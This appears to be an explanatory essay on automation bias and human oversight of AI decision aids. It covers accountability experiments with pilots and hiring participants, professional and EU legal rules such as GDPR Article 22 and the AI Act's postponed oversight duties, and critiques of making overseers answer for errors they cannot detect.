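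In a study published in 2000, Skitka and colleagues tested accountability in flight simulations. According to *Check the box!*, making people responsible for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions reduced automation bias.

*Check the box!* cites research that may explain why accountability helped in the flight simulations but not in the hiring task. The research suggests that people perform better when they are responsible for how they decide, but not when they are responsible for the outcome. This explanation fits the flight simulations poorly, since accuracy is an outcome. It also doesn't fully fit the hiring task, where participants expected questions about their reasoning.

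The effort of checking may explain more. In the study in the NASA report, students could check the aid's instruction by glancing at a gauge they knew was accurate. In the hiring task, participants had to open several pages for each applicant, compare them with the job description and make a judgement, without a perfectly reliable source to check it against. Feeling accountable may be enough to make people glance at a gauge but not to make them spend ten minutes reading. *Check the box!* also notes that people in experiments expect researchers to evaluate them, so even participants who received only the basic instructions may have felt responsible.

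Holding professionals accountable had less effect. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of highly automated aircraft fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Making some of the pilots accountable did not significantly affect their performance. But pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation were more likely to check it against other information, and they made fewer errors.

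This is rare evidence that professionals who feel accountable check more carefully. It does not prove that the feeling made them more careful, because the researchers made this comparison only after the experiment, and careful pilots may be more likely to describe themselves as accountable. If the feeling does matter, imposing accountability from outside failed to produce it in this experiment. Long training or an airline's culture might work better, but the study did not test either.

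The pilots also tended to "remember" seeing signals that they had expected but that never appeared. A professional may therefore sincerely report checking a recommendation when she did not, which is another reason to record checks directly.

### Rules that name a human

Professional bodies and lawmakers use the same remedy on a larger scale when they tell professionals that they are responsible. The official guidance for American doctors and English judges, for example, settles whom a patient or litigant can hold to account. But if doctors and judges already accept that they are responsible, telling them again may affect their decisions as little as the full-responsibility statement did in China.

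The Federation of State Medical Boards also expects doctors to document why they depart from an AI's advice. Like Liu and Wu's reminders, this duty arises when the doctor and the software disagree, but it applies only to a doctor who rejects the advice, which gives her a reason to follow it. A more neutral rule would require a written reason after every disagreement, whichever way the doctor decided. Requiring a signature may have its own drawback, since Ackerhans and colleagues' mostly student participants found software that required one somewhat more threatening.

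European law goes further by requiring human involvement. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, an employer generally cannot let software alone reject a job applicant, with exceptions such as when the applicant explicitly consents. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires developers of systems it classes as high-risk to design them so that a person can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias and override the output. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Naming a recruiter as the overseer does not in itself make her personally liable if the software discriminates.

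Most of these duties do not apply yet. According to the law firm Cooley, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 extended the deadlines for high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, in fields such as employment and access to essential services, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, including many medical devices. The Luxembourg industry federation FEDIL lists human oversight among the postponed duties and gives employment screening and credit scoring as examples of stand-alone systems. Recruiters and loan officers will therefore come under the oversight rules before many doctors.

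### Answering for what nobody can check

Critics object that such rules hold people responsible for things they cannot check. Malin and colleagues cite work by Green and by Laux, who argue that people often cannot do the monitoring the rules expect. An organisation may then trust flawed software more because somebody is supposedly monitoring it.

Suppose a bank asks a loan officer to oversee a credit model. If a file misstates an applicant's income by a factor of ten, she can notice and phone him. But she cannot tell from one file whether the model is too harsh on people who have recently moved house, because that pattern appears only across thousands of applications. If the bank later discovers the problem, her name will be on many of the refusals even though she had no way to detect it. The physicians in Liège similarly complained that they would have to answer for errors in systems they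 did not control.

Defenders of the rules can reply that the rules give overseers control as well as blame. A bank that must appoint a competent overseer with real authority has to train her and let her reject the model's output. She can cite the law when she asks for more time or better information, and a regulator can check whether she received them. People can also catch many errors themselves. In the hiring experiment, anyone who opened the profiles could have found the dashboard's mistakes, but in a sixth of the selections the participant opened none.

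The reply is convincing for errors like the wrong income, which the loan officer can fairly answer for, but much weaker for the model's treatment of people who have moved, which the bank and the developer are better placed to test. A rule that makes her "responsible for the decision" covers both without distinguishing them. Formal authority may not be enough either, since supervisors in Allegheny County could override their tool but worried that managers were counting how often they did.

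Malin and colleagues argue that redesigning the software would do more than reminding people of the rules. They recommend showing applicants unranked or in random order, so that recruiters do not concentrate on those at the top. They did not test this, and a recruiter with 400 applications may need some ranking to get through them.

Liu and Wu recommend that the software show a reminder when a doctor disagrees with it, but they warn that people may start to ignore these reminders. The reminders also cannot help when the doctor and the software make the same mistake, because they appear only when the two disagree. In their trial, a physician who made the same wrong diagnosis as GPT-5.2 went straight on to the next case.
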